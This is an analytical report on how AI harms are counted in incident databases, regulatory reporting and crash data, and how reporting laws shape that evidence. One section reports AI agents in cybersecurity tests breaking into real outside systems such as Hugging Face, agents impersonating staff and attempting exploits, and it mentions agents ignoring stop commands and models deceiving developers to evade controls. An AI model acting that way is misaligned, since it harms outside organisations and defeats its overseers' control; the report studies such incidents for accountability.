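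AI devices are hard to identify in public records because most databases do not label them. The FDA keeps a separate list, which it says is incomplete, and Ong and her co-authors doubted whether some of the devices on it belonged there. In many countries the manufacturer decides whether to describe a product as AI, and marketing may influence that decision. A count of AI device reports can therefore include reports about ordinary software advertised as AI and miss reports about products whose manufacturers do not mention their algorithms.

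In *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024) set out a plan to compare the United States, Britain and Australia, the three places where they had found searchable records. The records differ even among these three. Britain publishes manufacturers' safety notices instead of the reports themselves. Australia's database has no term for AI, so they planned to search for "software" and screen the results by hand.

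The researchers meant to finish in August 2024, but their results do not appear to have been published. Ong and colleagues, who include several of the same people, cite only the plan. They had to search each database differently, and automated text analysis was not accurate enough to replace reading the reports. The reports varied so much in detail that Ong and colleagues compare the result to driving in severe fog, where they could see enough to avoid a truck but not smaller objects. Kale and colleagues had expected especially few reports of indirect harm, such as an illness that gets worse because an AI tool gave a doctor the wrong answer.

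## How representative are public databases of AI incidents?

Reports to medical regulators leave out chatbots, deepfakes, hiring software and most other AI products. Two of the best-known databases that cover these products are the AI Incident Database, which people edit by hand, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which sorts news automatically. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich countries, runs the monitor. Both databases draw mainly on news coverage, so an event usually has to interest a journalist before it can be included.

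### One built by hand, one by machine

Anyone can send an article to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Editors decide whether the article describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, and they group articles about the same event under one incident number. They interpret harm loosely, and according to *From Incidents to Insights*, contributors need only a plausible argument that harm occurred.

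By March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 articles. Most contributors had submitted a single article, but a handful had submitted hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a few people happen to read.

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its yearly report on AI, reports that the hand-edited AI Incident Database has higher-quality records but is skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases. Even so, the database's newest entries in November 2026 included a notice from the Japanese city of Toyooka about a self-driving bus that had hit a stone wall, and a warning from Slovenia's Medical Chamber about a faked video of a surgeon.

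The OECD's monitor uses Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor handles the roughly 1,000 events a day that relate to AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The models then process the individual articles and change an event's label if most of its articles fit a different one. Finally, software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

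| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Contributors and editors | Language models |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Harm, or plausible future harm |
| Languages | Mostly English | Many |
| New entries in autumn 2026 | About 2 a day | About 24 a day |

The last figure comes from the monitor's running total. The OECD listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026, and OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 at the start of December. (The methodology page gives two daily averages, about 10 and about 30.)

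Many of these entries do not describe anything that has gone wrong. Entries dated 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could make asset prices collapse, a credit-rating agency's stress test, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. All three are hazards under the OECD's definition. Treating the total of 19,533 as a count of harms would therefore be a serious error.

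### What counts as one incident?

Even when harm has clearly occurred, it can be hard to decide how many incidents to count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm has no obvious end, since many children went into foster care. Editors could treat the whole scandal as one incident or each family's case as a separate one.

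Popular software makes this problem worse because it can fail thousands of people in the same way. The database's editors have proposed recording such repeats as "variants" of a known incident. For now, each entry adds one to the total, however many people it involves. One entry covers a Florida couple whom scammers reportedly targeted with a fake image of their missing puppy. Another covers Discord's automated moderation system, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and a third covers a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims.

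Some harms are too numerous for a list of incidents to represent. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. One day at that rate would produce about 160,000 images, more than 400 times the number of incidents Stanford HAI counted for all of 2025.

The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A death that returns to the news when the family sues could therefore count twice. The software also sometimes seems to split one event into two entries and combine one of them with a different event. On 1 December 2026, the monitor had one entry about an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks and another that appears to combine the same attack with a British test on a simulated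 network.

### Harms that make the news

Journalists can report a car crash more easily than a slow loss of privacy, which has no particular day, place or victim to describe. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, told Booth that harms to privacy, rights and public information are less obvious in any single incident but add up to a great deal. Paeth and colleagues describe a related problem with recommendation algorithms, which might harm society without noticeably affecting any one person. The editors include such cases but find them among the hardest to analyse.

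Failures inside companies are also hard to see because companies seldom disclose them, partly for fear of lawsuits. *From Incidents to Insights* found an official response for only 5.8% of the incidents added since the database began collecting companies' own accounts. OECD's *AI Incidents* says that the incidents reported in the media are probably a small subset of all incidents, because many never become public.

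The 148 entries from May to July 2026 give an idea of which incidents get into the database. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, sorted them all by theme in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

| Theme | New entries |
|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 |
| Political manipulation | 25 |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual imagery | 12 |
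| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or similar risks | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Decisions by public bodies and other institutions | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Reported errors in formal records outnumber reported harms involving jobs, pricing and profiling by almost four to one, probably partly because they are easier to discover. When a judge penalises a lawyer for citing cases that don't exist, the ruling is usually public and names the lawyer, but a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that one was involved.

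Atherton warns readers not to treat the themes as measures of frequency, and explains how one cluster arose. Reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to look more closely at the local press and then work backwards, collecting incidents that had received little or no attention abroad. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 about political manipulation. Other countries might have as many entries if an editor had searched their newspapers as thoroughly. Atherton's search made the database more complete but comparisons between countries less reliable.

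Journalists' interests also change over time. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a student project on the database's blog, used software to group the database's articles by content. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of robots then fell sharply, while articles about broader social effects, such as those of predictive policing, became more common. From 2023, much of the coverage was about ChatGPT and other generative AI. The students interpret the decline in robot stories as a change in journalists' focus, which seems more likely than a sudden improvement in robot safety.

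The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes, among them synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It found that some themes had a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others only intermittent attention. A theme's share can shrink even while its number of reports grows. If health stories rose from 50 out of 500 to 80 out of 1,600, for example, their share would fall from 10% to 5%. A policymaker who assumed that problems with shrinking shares were being solved could be making a serious mistake.

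### Why one tracker had 600 labour incidents and the other 57

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, searched for incidents affecting workers on 1 August 2024 and found 600 in the OECD's monitor and 57 in the AI Incident Database. Much of the difference comes from how Ledford had to search them.

The OECD's software had already labelled the groups affected by each event, so Ledford could select those involving workers in the United States since January 2023. The worker label was broad, covering people whose jobs AI might replace as well as people under pressure to build AI systems. Of the 600 events, 35% were marked as future threats, which leaves about 390 that were not.

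The AI Incident Database had no such label, so Ledford searched its articles for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace" and read through the 126 incidents this turned up. Ledford kept only cases in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk in the workplace. That ruled out speculation, staff disputes at AI companies, errors in unemployment benefits and most deepfakes.

| Comparison | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database | Ratio |
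|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 600 | 57 | 10.5 |
| Without future threats | 390 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Also using the 126 matches before Ledford screened them | 390 | 126 | 3.1 |

On this rough calculation, differences in definition and screening account for a factor of about 3.4, leaving a factor of about 3.1 for everything else. The second factor probably understates how much more the OECD collected, because the database's 126 matches come from all countries and years, while the OECD's 390 cover one country over 19 months. But the search terms will have missed some relevant entries in the database, and the OECD's software may have split single events into several. The OECD has also replaced its sorting method since Ledford's search, so the same comparison today could give quite different results.

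The larger collection was not necessarily more representative. Ledford found that its worker incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, where Hollywood strikes over AI had drawn heavy coverage, and that 70% of those in that sector were future threats. Someone using the 600 incidents to plan labour policy might conclude that actors and writers faced more danger from AI than warehouse or call-centre workers, when the actors and writers may just have had better access to the press.

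### How large was the rise in incidents?

Incidents in the AI Incident Database "rose 50% year-over-year from 2022 to 2024", according to Booth. This could mean 50% over the whole period or 50% in each of the two years. Stanford HAI counts 233 incidents in 2024, which implies about 155 in 2022 on the first reading (233 ÷ 1.5) and about 104 on the second (233 ÷ 1.5²). The second is more plausible. A jump to 155 in 2022 would be surprising, because Stanford HAI's yearly counts had stayed under 100 until then, and Chen and colleagues note that the database took in fewer reports that year.

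Chen and colleagues attribute the small number of incidents collected in 2022 to limits on data collection rather than a real decline. If they are right, the 124% increase from 2022 to 2024 is measured from a starting point that was too low. For example, if a normal year's work would have found 130 incidents in 2022 instead of 104, the increase would be 79%.

The count rose by another 55% in 2025, to 362, but editors are still adding events from that year. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that totals for past years keep changing. Of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026, at least 37 concern events dated 2025, enough to raise that year's total by a tenth. At least ten more concern earlier events. One of these is a lawsuit over a stroke during a May 2023 operation that used TruDi, the surgical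 navigation system discussed in the previous section. Because of such late additions, the newest year in any chart tends to show fewer incidents than it will a year later.

More recent counts have to be inferred from incident numbers. The AI Incident Database had reached number 1253 by the end of October 2025, Atherton reports 108 additions over the next three months, and the newest entry in mid-November 2026 was number 1828. If editors skipped no numbers, the pace of additions was as follows.

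| Period | New entries | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2025 | 101 | 34 |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

The pace rose by more than three-quarters in about a year, partly because of editorial work. The Kosovo entries alone account for 15 of the 39 extra entries between the third and fourth rows.

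The OECD's figures are consistent with this. Stanford HAI reports that they peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. But in November 2024 the OECD switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models for classifying news, and it was still reclassifying earlier entries when it described the change. Until it finishes, any comparison of counts from before and after the switch will partly reflect the change in method.

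### More harm, more use or more attention?

AI may well be causing more harm than it did in 2022, since far more people use it and deepfakes have become cheaper and more convincing. That doesn't mean each use has become more dangerous. As with the TruDi reports, greater use and fuller reporting could produce the same rise in recorded incidents. For example, if use had doubled and journalists and editors had become 25% more likely to pick up each case, a 2.25-fold rise in recorded incidents would mean that harm per use had fallen by 10%.

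Atherton told Booth that growing media scrutiny explains part of the rise. The OECD's monitor offers a partial check because it tracks all AI news events, including harmless ones. Incidents and hazards have increased in number but fallen as a share of AI news. The falling share is weak evidence about safety, because more coverage of product launches or stock prices could lower it even if harm did not decrease.

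People may also apply a definition more broadly as they connect more of the world's problems with AI, even if the formal wording stays the same, as the AI Incident Database's did between 2024 and 2025. One of the OECD's incidents from December 2026 concerns data centres that displace farmland and raise farmers' energy costs. Farmers may have good reason to object, but this is a very different sort of AI failure from a chatbot that gives dangerous advice.

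A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey provides evidence that doesn't depend on journalists. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported at least one AI incident. Among those, the share reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and the share reporting one or two fell from 42% to 29%. That suggests some increase, but the remaining group, which would include organisations with more than five incidents, also shrank, from 28% to 21%. The survey provides little support for a rise of 55%. However, it covers organisations, and many of the victims in the database are private individuals who encountered a deepfake on social media.

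The overall trend also combines rises in some categories with falls in others. Booth reports that incidents involving scams, disinformation and other malicious uses have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. The fall in discrimination reports is more likely to reflect at least some journalists moving on to newer subjects than employers and banks suddenly ceasing to use biased systems.

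These categories come from an MIT tracker that uses language models to classify the database's entries. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study comparing eight models with two expert reviewers to test whether the models classify incidents as consistently as people do. Better classification would make trends within the database easier to see, but it would not add incidents that journalists never covered.

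### Four companies in one summer

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published an independent investigation in August. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. It examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had done something similar. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

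The number of these disclosures rose steeply over the summer. The behaviour may have become more common, since newer models are better at cybersecurity and several companies were running similar tests. But the news about OpenAI could also have led other companies to search their old logs or admit to cases they already knew about, which would be stimulated reporting.

The order of the announcements fits this explanation but does not prove it. Except for the July break-in, the dates are when the public found out, which may be long after the test. To settle the matter, one would need to know when each test took place, when someone first noticed the problem and why they were looking. If Anthropic's four cases dated from before July and staff found them by searching old records, the quick succession of announcements would be weak evidence that the models had changed. If the cases all came after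 July and the company had not changed how it monitored its tests, the evidence for a real increase would be much stronger.

A company also has less control over whether and when an incident becomes public if an outsider finds it. British government testers reported a separate case involving Claude. In November, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that agents operated by Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, had attempted exploits on Epoch's website and impersonated staff in late October. Epoch published its report within about three weeks of the events, but did not name the models or their developers because it had not independently verified which ones were involved. After the summer's news, an organisation with unexpected AI agents on its website had a clearer reason to investigate them and tell the public.

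Reports prompted by an earlier disclosure can still be accurate. If the first disclosure made other companies look harder for incidents, the public record became more complete, and the earlier lack of reports was misleading. The timing of database entries also complicates counts. Atherton explains that editors processed several late-July events involving AI agents after the cut-off for the May-to-July roundup, so a count by date of entry would place them in the following quarter.

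### Questions the databases can answer

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure is possible. In April 2026 a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and ended up in a waterway. Engineers at other companies don't need to know how often this happens before checking whether their own cars recognise floodwater. The same is true of an AI agent that ignores commands to stop, or a fake video that persuades a pensioner to hand over savings.

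Several cases together can also show how a failure tends to unfold and what happens afterwards. *From Incidents to Insights* used the database to compare incidents that drew a response from the companies involved with those that did not. It found that knowing who was responsible did not reliably lead to accountability. The paper presents this as a pattern among the documented cases, which may not represent all AI incidents.

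The databases cannot show how common a failure is, because they omit unreported cases and don't record how much the systems are used. They are also a poor basis for comparing companies. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer, according to Booth. Atherton explained that when a scam spreads on Facebook, the report implicates Meta but usually leaves out which tool the scammers used to make it. The incident then counts toward Meta's total but not the toolmaker's.

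An empty search result is the easiest to misread, because it may mean that a failure never happened, that nobody noticed it, that no journalist thought it worth a story, or that the database lists it under another name. Ledford's search for "scheduling" found six incidents, all relevant, but missed the other 51 labour incidents in the same database.

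## Does a legal duty to report solve the problem?

Journalists can't cover an AI failure that a company keeps to itself, and the company usually loses nothing by staying quiet. A legal duty to report can change that by adding a penalty for silence. It helps much less with failures that nobody has noticed or connected with the AI, because companies can report only what they know.

The table compares five such duties. The European Union's AI Act contains two, one for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and one for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier models, meaning the most advanced general-purpose ones. The fifth is the US order on crashes of cars that partly or fully drive themselves.

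| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable models | California | New York | US vehicle crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developer | Developer | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Companies named in the order |
| Trigger | Serious harm, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Serious incident | Four kinds of critical incident | Same as California | Crash with the automation on, above a set severity |
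| Who judges that it is met | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Company, but mostly from plain facts |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 5 days, or monthly for minor crashes |
| Maximum penalty | Mostly up to member states | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | About $28,000 a day, up to about $139 million |
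| What the public sees | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Yearly anonymous summary | Yearly report | Most of each report |
| In force, December 2026 | Only in part | Yes | Yes | From January 2027 | Yes |

### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act divides monitoring duties between deployers and developers ("providers" in the Act). Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the developer immediately about any serious incident. Article 72 requires developers to collect data on how their systems perform in use.

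Article 73 then requires the developer to tell the national authority once it has established that the AI caused a serious incident, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the report is normally due within 15 days of the developer or deployer becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must also investigate, and warn the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. This warning could save evidence that a routine software update would otherwise destroy.

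Most of this has little practical effect yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, including Article 26. They will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter, have applied since 2 August 2026. But the regulation also postponed the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk, so the duty to report incidents involving such systems probably has little practical force for now.

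The delay arose because the bodies writing the technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems. The Commission was also late with its guidance on the reporting duty, which the Act required by 2 August 2025. It did not issue a draft for comment until 26 September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025).

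Systems already on the market before the new dates will stay outside the rules unless their developers significantly change the design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. European incident data will therefore under-represent older products for years, and developers have a small extra reason not to change old designs significantly.

Developers will also have to decide which harms qualify. In the case of the bank that lent a customer too much because its AI tool had misread his payslip, it is not obvious that an unaffordable loan is "serious harm to property", even if the tool counted as high-risk. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined. If the tool had instead rejected women more often than men, the developer would have nothing to report until it concluded that its own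 product had contributed to a breach of anti-discrimination law.

These reports would not include the case of the woman whose sepsis the hospital's tool missed. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and harm to health falls under the separate medical device rules.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

The delay did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, as the National Law Review points out. The main duty, in Article 55, requires developers of the most capable models to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company about the Commission, but it would not stop someone suing the company from using the facts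 in the report.

The best-known case so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, but specialists disagree about whether the EU AI Act required it to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it did. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers AI tests of this kind.

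If Hennis is right, OpenAI chose to report this incident, so the filing is weak evidence of what companies will do when they would rather not report. OpenAI had reasons to be open here, since the victim was another company that had caught the intruders itself.

The break-in also shows that one organisation can detect an incident while another identifies its cause. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. If OpenAI had never made the connection, the event might have been recorded as an ordinary hack, and OpenAI would not have known it had anything to report.

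*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission followed up on safety incidents by questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

### California and New York

Before California passed its law, an expert group advised the governor to consider this kind of reporting. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that even perfect safety policies could not prevent every serious harm, so the state needed a way to learn about harms after release. They thought existing regulators could act on many of the reports without new powers.

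SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is much narrower than that argument might suggest. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event it covers:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

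Only the fourth can apply before anyone is harmed. No injuries have been reported from the Hugging Face break-in, so it would have to fall under that one. OpenAI would have had to decide three questions on which reasonable lawyers could disagree: whether its agents had deceived it, whether a cybersecurity test counts as a test designed to provoke deception, and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

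New York originally planned to tie its definition of a reportable incident to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but the final RAISE Act uses California's definition. Neither state's law requires deployers to report incidents, so a hospital or bank that discovers a fault in its AI does not have to report it under these laws.

The penalties may be too small to change a large company's decision. The expected cost of staying silent is roughly the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone finds out. Suppose a company with a turnover of $10 billion thinks that chance is 10%, and expects an honest report to add $5 million to its legal costs. Staying silent would have the lower expected cost unless the penalty exceeded about $50 million, or 0.5% of the company's turnover.

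| | Maximum penalty | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $100,000 | $5 million |
| EU, most capable models | $300 million | $30 million | $5 million |

On these invented figures, a company that cared only about money would report in Europe and keep quiet in California. The comparison leaves out the damage to its reputation if the truth came out, which could easily exceed $1 million. Staff might also speak up, and SB 53 protects some of those who do. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the law allows penalties only against developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

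The public will learn little about individual cases because California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will instead publish anonymous totals once a year, starting in 2027. If the first summary lists very few incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether few occurred, few met the definition or few companies complied.

Congress has not created a national equivalent. None of the federal bills on the subject, including H.R. 9333, has become law.

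### Five years of crash reports

The order that the road-safety regulator NHTSA issued in 2021 is the fullest test of mandatory reporting for AI. Its best feature is that a company must report a serious enough crash, such as one in which an airbag inflated or someone went to hospital, if the automation was on around the time. The company does not have to decide whether the automation was to blame, which is the judgment that gives developers the most discretion under the AI Act.

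The order has also made withholding facts costly. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Without a duty to report, NHTSA would have had a much weaker basis for punishing the omission.

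But a company can report only the crashes it knows about, so a carmaker that receives more data from its cars may report more crashes under the order. When NHTSA first published the data in June 2022, Tesla, whose cars transmit a lot of data, accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance, and Honda for 90. If Tesla had learned of 90% of its reportable crashes and Honda of only 10%, the true numbers would have been about 303 and 900. Those percentages are invented, but Tesla could have reported more crashes than Honda while having fewer, even if both companies fully complied with the order.

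A duty that applies only to known crashes may discourage companies from collecting better data. A carmaker that installs better sensors and transmitters will learn of more crashes and have to report them, and newspapers may describe its cars as more dangerous. This effect is probably small because carmakers have other reasons to want the data, such as fixing faults and defending lawsuits. It would be larger for a company that had no other use for the data.

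In June 2025 NHTSA amended the order to reduce paperwork. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car needed towing, and they can leave out crashes of fully automated cars that cause less than $1,000 of property damage and no injury. The changes are sensible enough for finding defects, but the number of reported driver-assistance crashes will fall after June 2025 even if the cars are no safer. To compare the two periods, an analyst would have to remove the earlier crashes that would no longer qualify.

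### What Waymo's mileage adds

NHTSA's crash reports contain no mileage, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes its own comparison with human drivers. According to a November 2026 article in Fortune, the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

This is far better evidence than a count of crashes because it has a denominator and because outsiders can check many of Waymo's crashes against the reports the company must file with NHTSA. A company that left a crash out of its analysis would also have to leave it out of a legally required report, or risk someone noticing the difference.

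The comparison is the weaker part, because Waymo chooses which human drivers count as comparable. The police never hear about many human crashes, whereas Waymo's cars record nearly everything, so a comparison with police records alone would make Waymo look worse than it is. Waymo's earlier analyses raised the human crash rate to allow for this. By a federal estimate, police reports miss about a third of injury crashes. Waymo had 18 injury crashes for every 100 by human drivers. If that 100 includes the same adjustment, the human figure without it would be about 68, and Waymo's would be 74% lower (1 − 18 ÷ 68) instead of 82% lower.

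Waymo operates only in certain cities, and its cars can avoid conditions that human drivers face, so a fair comparison would need human crash rates for the same streets and, ideally, the same weather and times of day. Even 270 million miles provides limited evidence about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and at that rate we would expect only about three over that distance.

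Insurance claims provide a partly independent check, because the people who file them have no interest in making Waymo look safe. In 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with Swiss Re's records for human drivers. They found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo. The injury figure is based on only two claims, Waymo staff co-wrote the study, and Waymo again supplied the mileage. Still, the result agrees with Waymo's own findings, and Waymo could not have produced it just by failing to report crashes.

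A regulator that collected mileage from every company could make such comparisons without relying on the operator with the best results to publish them. Waymo had good reason to publish, but a company with a worse record might not. In May 2026, NHTSA decided not to require companies to report mileage, so the public will probably continue to know most about the companies that want to publicize their safety records.

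### Do recorded incidents show any sign of compliance?

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz compared incidents in the AI Incident Database with legal duties and voluntary standards. They began with 1,365 incidents and kept 480 after removing those from before 2020, scams, deliberate misuse and other cases they considered irrelevant. They then used software to search the reports for words suggesting that a company had monitored its system, notified an authority or withdrawn the product.

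Of the 480 incidents, 77.1% showed no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Of those judged to fall under Article 73, 82.9% showed no evidence of a report to an authority. Companies had detected only 24 incidents (5%) through their own monitoring, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases had brought the rest to light.

These figures are better read as a measure of how little the public can tell about compliance. They do not show that companies broke the law, because Articles 72 and 73 did not apply until after the study appeared, and the sample was not limited to Europe. A newspaper article may also omit a confidential report to a regulator, so a company could have complied fully even if the article shows no evidence of it.

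The paper found at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring duty in 21 of the 24 incidents that companies detected themselves (87.5%), compared with 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). But the researchers used the way an incident was discovered as part of their evidence of monitoring, so a company that found the problem itself was likely to count as compliant almost by definition. The gap is therefore weak evidence of whether monitoring makes companies obey other rules.

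Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge two further problems. Companies that monitor their systems may be better run in general, and the database probably misses incidents that companies find and fix before anyone else notices. Companies could therefore be detecting far more than 5% of incidents themselves. A reporting duty could reveal those hidden cases if they were serious enough to qualify.

### When a mandate makes the data worse

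The hypothetical example at the start of this report, in which 1,000 harms led to 30 reports to a regulator, shows what a reporting mandate can and cannot do. Suppose a new law requires companies to pass on every record instead of 30% of them.

| | Noticed | Attributed to the AI | Recorded | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 500 | 250 | 100 | 30 |
| Law, with no other change | 500 | 250 | 100 | 100 |
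| Law, and companies record twice as much | 500 | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| Law, and companies record half as much | 500 | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Law, and companies also investigate half as much | 500 | 125 | 25 | 25 |

The second row is a large improvement, but the regulator still doesn't hear about 900 of the 1,000 harms. In the last row, the regulator receives fewer reports than it did without the law, and the company has 25 records to learn from instead of 100.

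A reporting duty that begins when a company becomes aware of an incident gives the company a reason not to find out, and companies already fear that their records will end up in court. It is therefore reasonable to worry that AI companies would look less hard for incidents, though nobody has measured how strong this effect would be. Duties to keep logs and monitor performance, like those in Articles 26 and 72 of the EU AI Act, are meant to prevent this. They are harder to enforce than a reporting deadline, because an inspector would have to judge whether a company had looked hard enough.

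Other companies may react by reporting too much. If the definition is vague and the penalty high, the safest course is to report anything that might qualify. A regulator whose staff can study 1,000 reports a year might receive 1,000 under a narrow duty, of which 100 reveal a serious fault, and 10,000 under a broad duty, of which 200 do. If the staff read 1,000 of the 10,000 at random, they would find about 20 serious faults instead of 100. Software could help them choose which reports to read, but probably not if companies had written the reports as vaguely as possible to protect themselves.

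Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. A wider duty creates more work for companies and for the authorities that receive the reports, especially if people have to read each one. This would be hardest on small companies, since a large developer can hire a compliance team. But some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, because harms that look trivial one at a time can be serious in total. The misread payslip is one such harm. The states' definition wouldn't cover it, and the EU's probably wouldn't either.

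A regulator could ease the conflict by copying the crash order and requiring brief, factual reports. A hospital might have to report every patient who developed septic shock while a sepsis tool was running, with the tool's scores and no opinion about the cause. Staff would still have to recognise the septic shock, but they would not need to blame the software or decide whether the harm was serious enough to report. The regulator could look for patterns across hospitals, though it would also need the number of patients the tool had monitored, and the crash order does not require the equivalent figure for cars.

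## Can the missing evidence be estimated or collected another way?

Even a well-enforced reporting law misses failures that nobody has noticed or connected with the AI. Anyone who still needs a figure can try to estimate what is missing, or collect data in a way that depends less on intermediaries. Estimating is cheaper, but it relies on an assumption that the existing data usually can't test.

### Giving some hospitals more weight

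Reweighting counts a site more heavily the lower its chance of entering the data. In the earlier example of 100 hospitals with the same AI tool, each well-staffed hospital had an 80% chance of sharing its error rate, and each of the others had a 10% chance. A well-staffed hospital that shares should therefore count 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8), and one of the others ten times (1 ÷ 0.1). The 16 well-staffed hospitals that shared now stand for 20, and the 8 others stand for 80:

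(20 × 2% + 80 × 5%) ÷ 100 = 4.4%

That is the true average, whereas the plain average of the 24 replies was 3.0%.

Dahabreh and colleagues set out two conditions for this to work with trials. After the analyst adjusts for measured differences, participants must have the same average outcomes as non-participants. Every relevant kind of potential participant must also have some chance of taking part. Both conditions must hold for invitations and for acceptances. If a regulator invites half of all rural hospitals and a fifth of those accept, each rural hospital has a 10% chance of inclusion, and those that take part should each count ten times.

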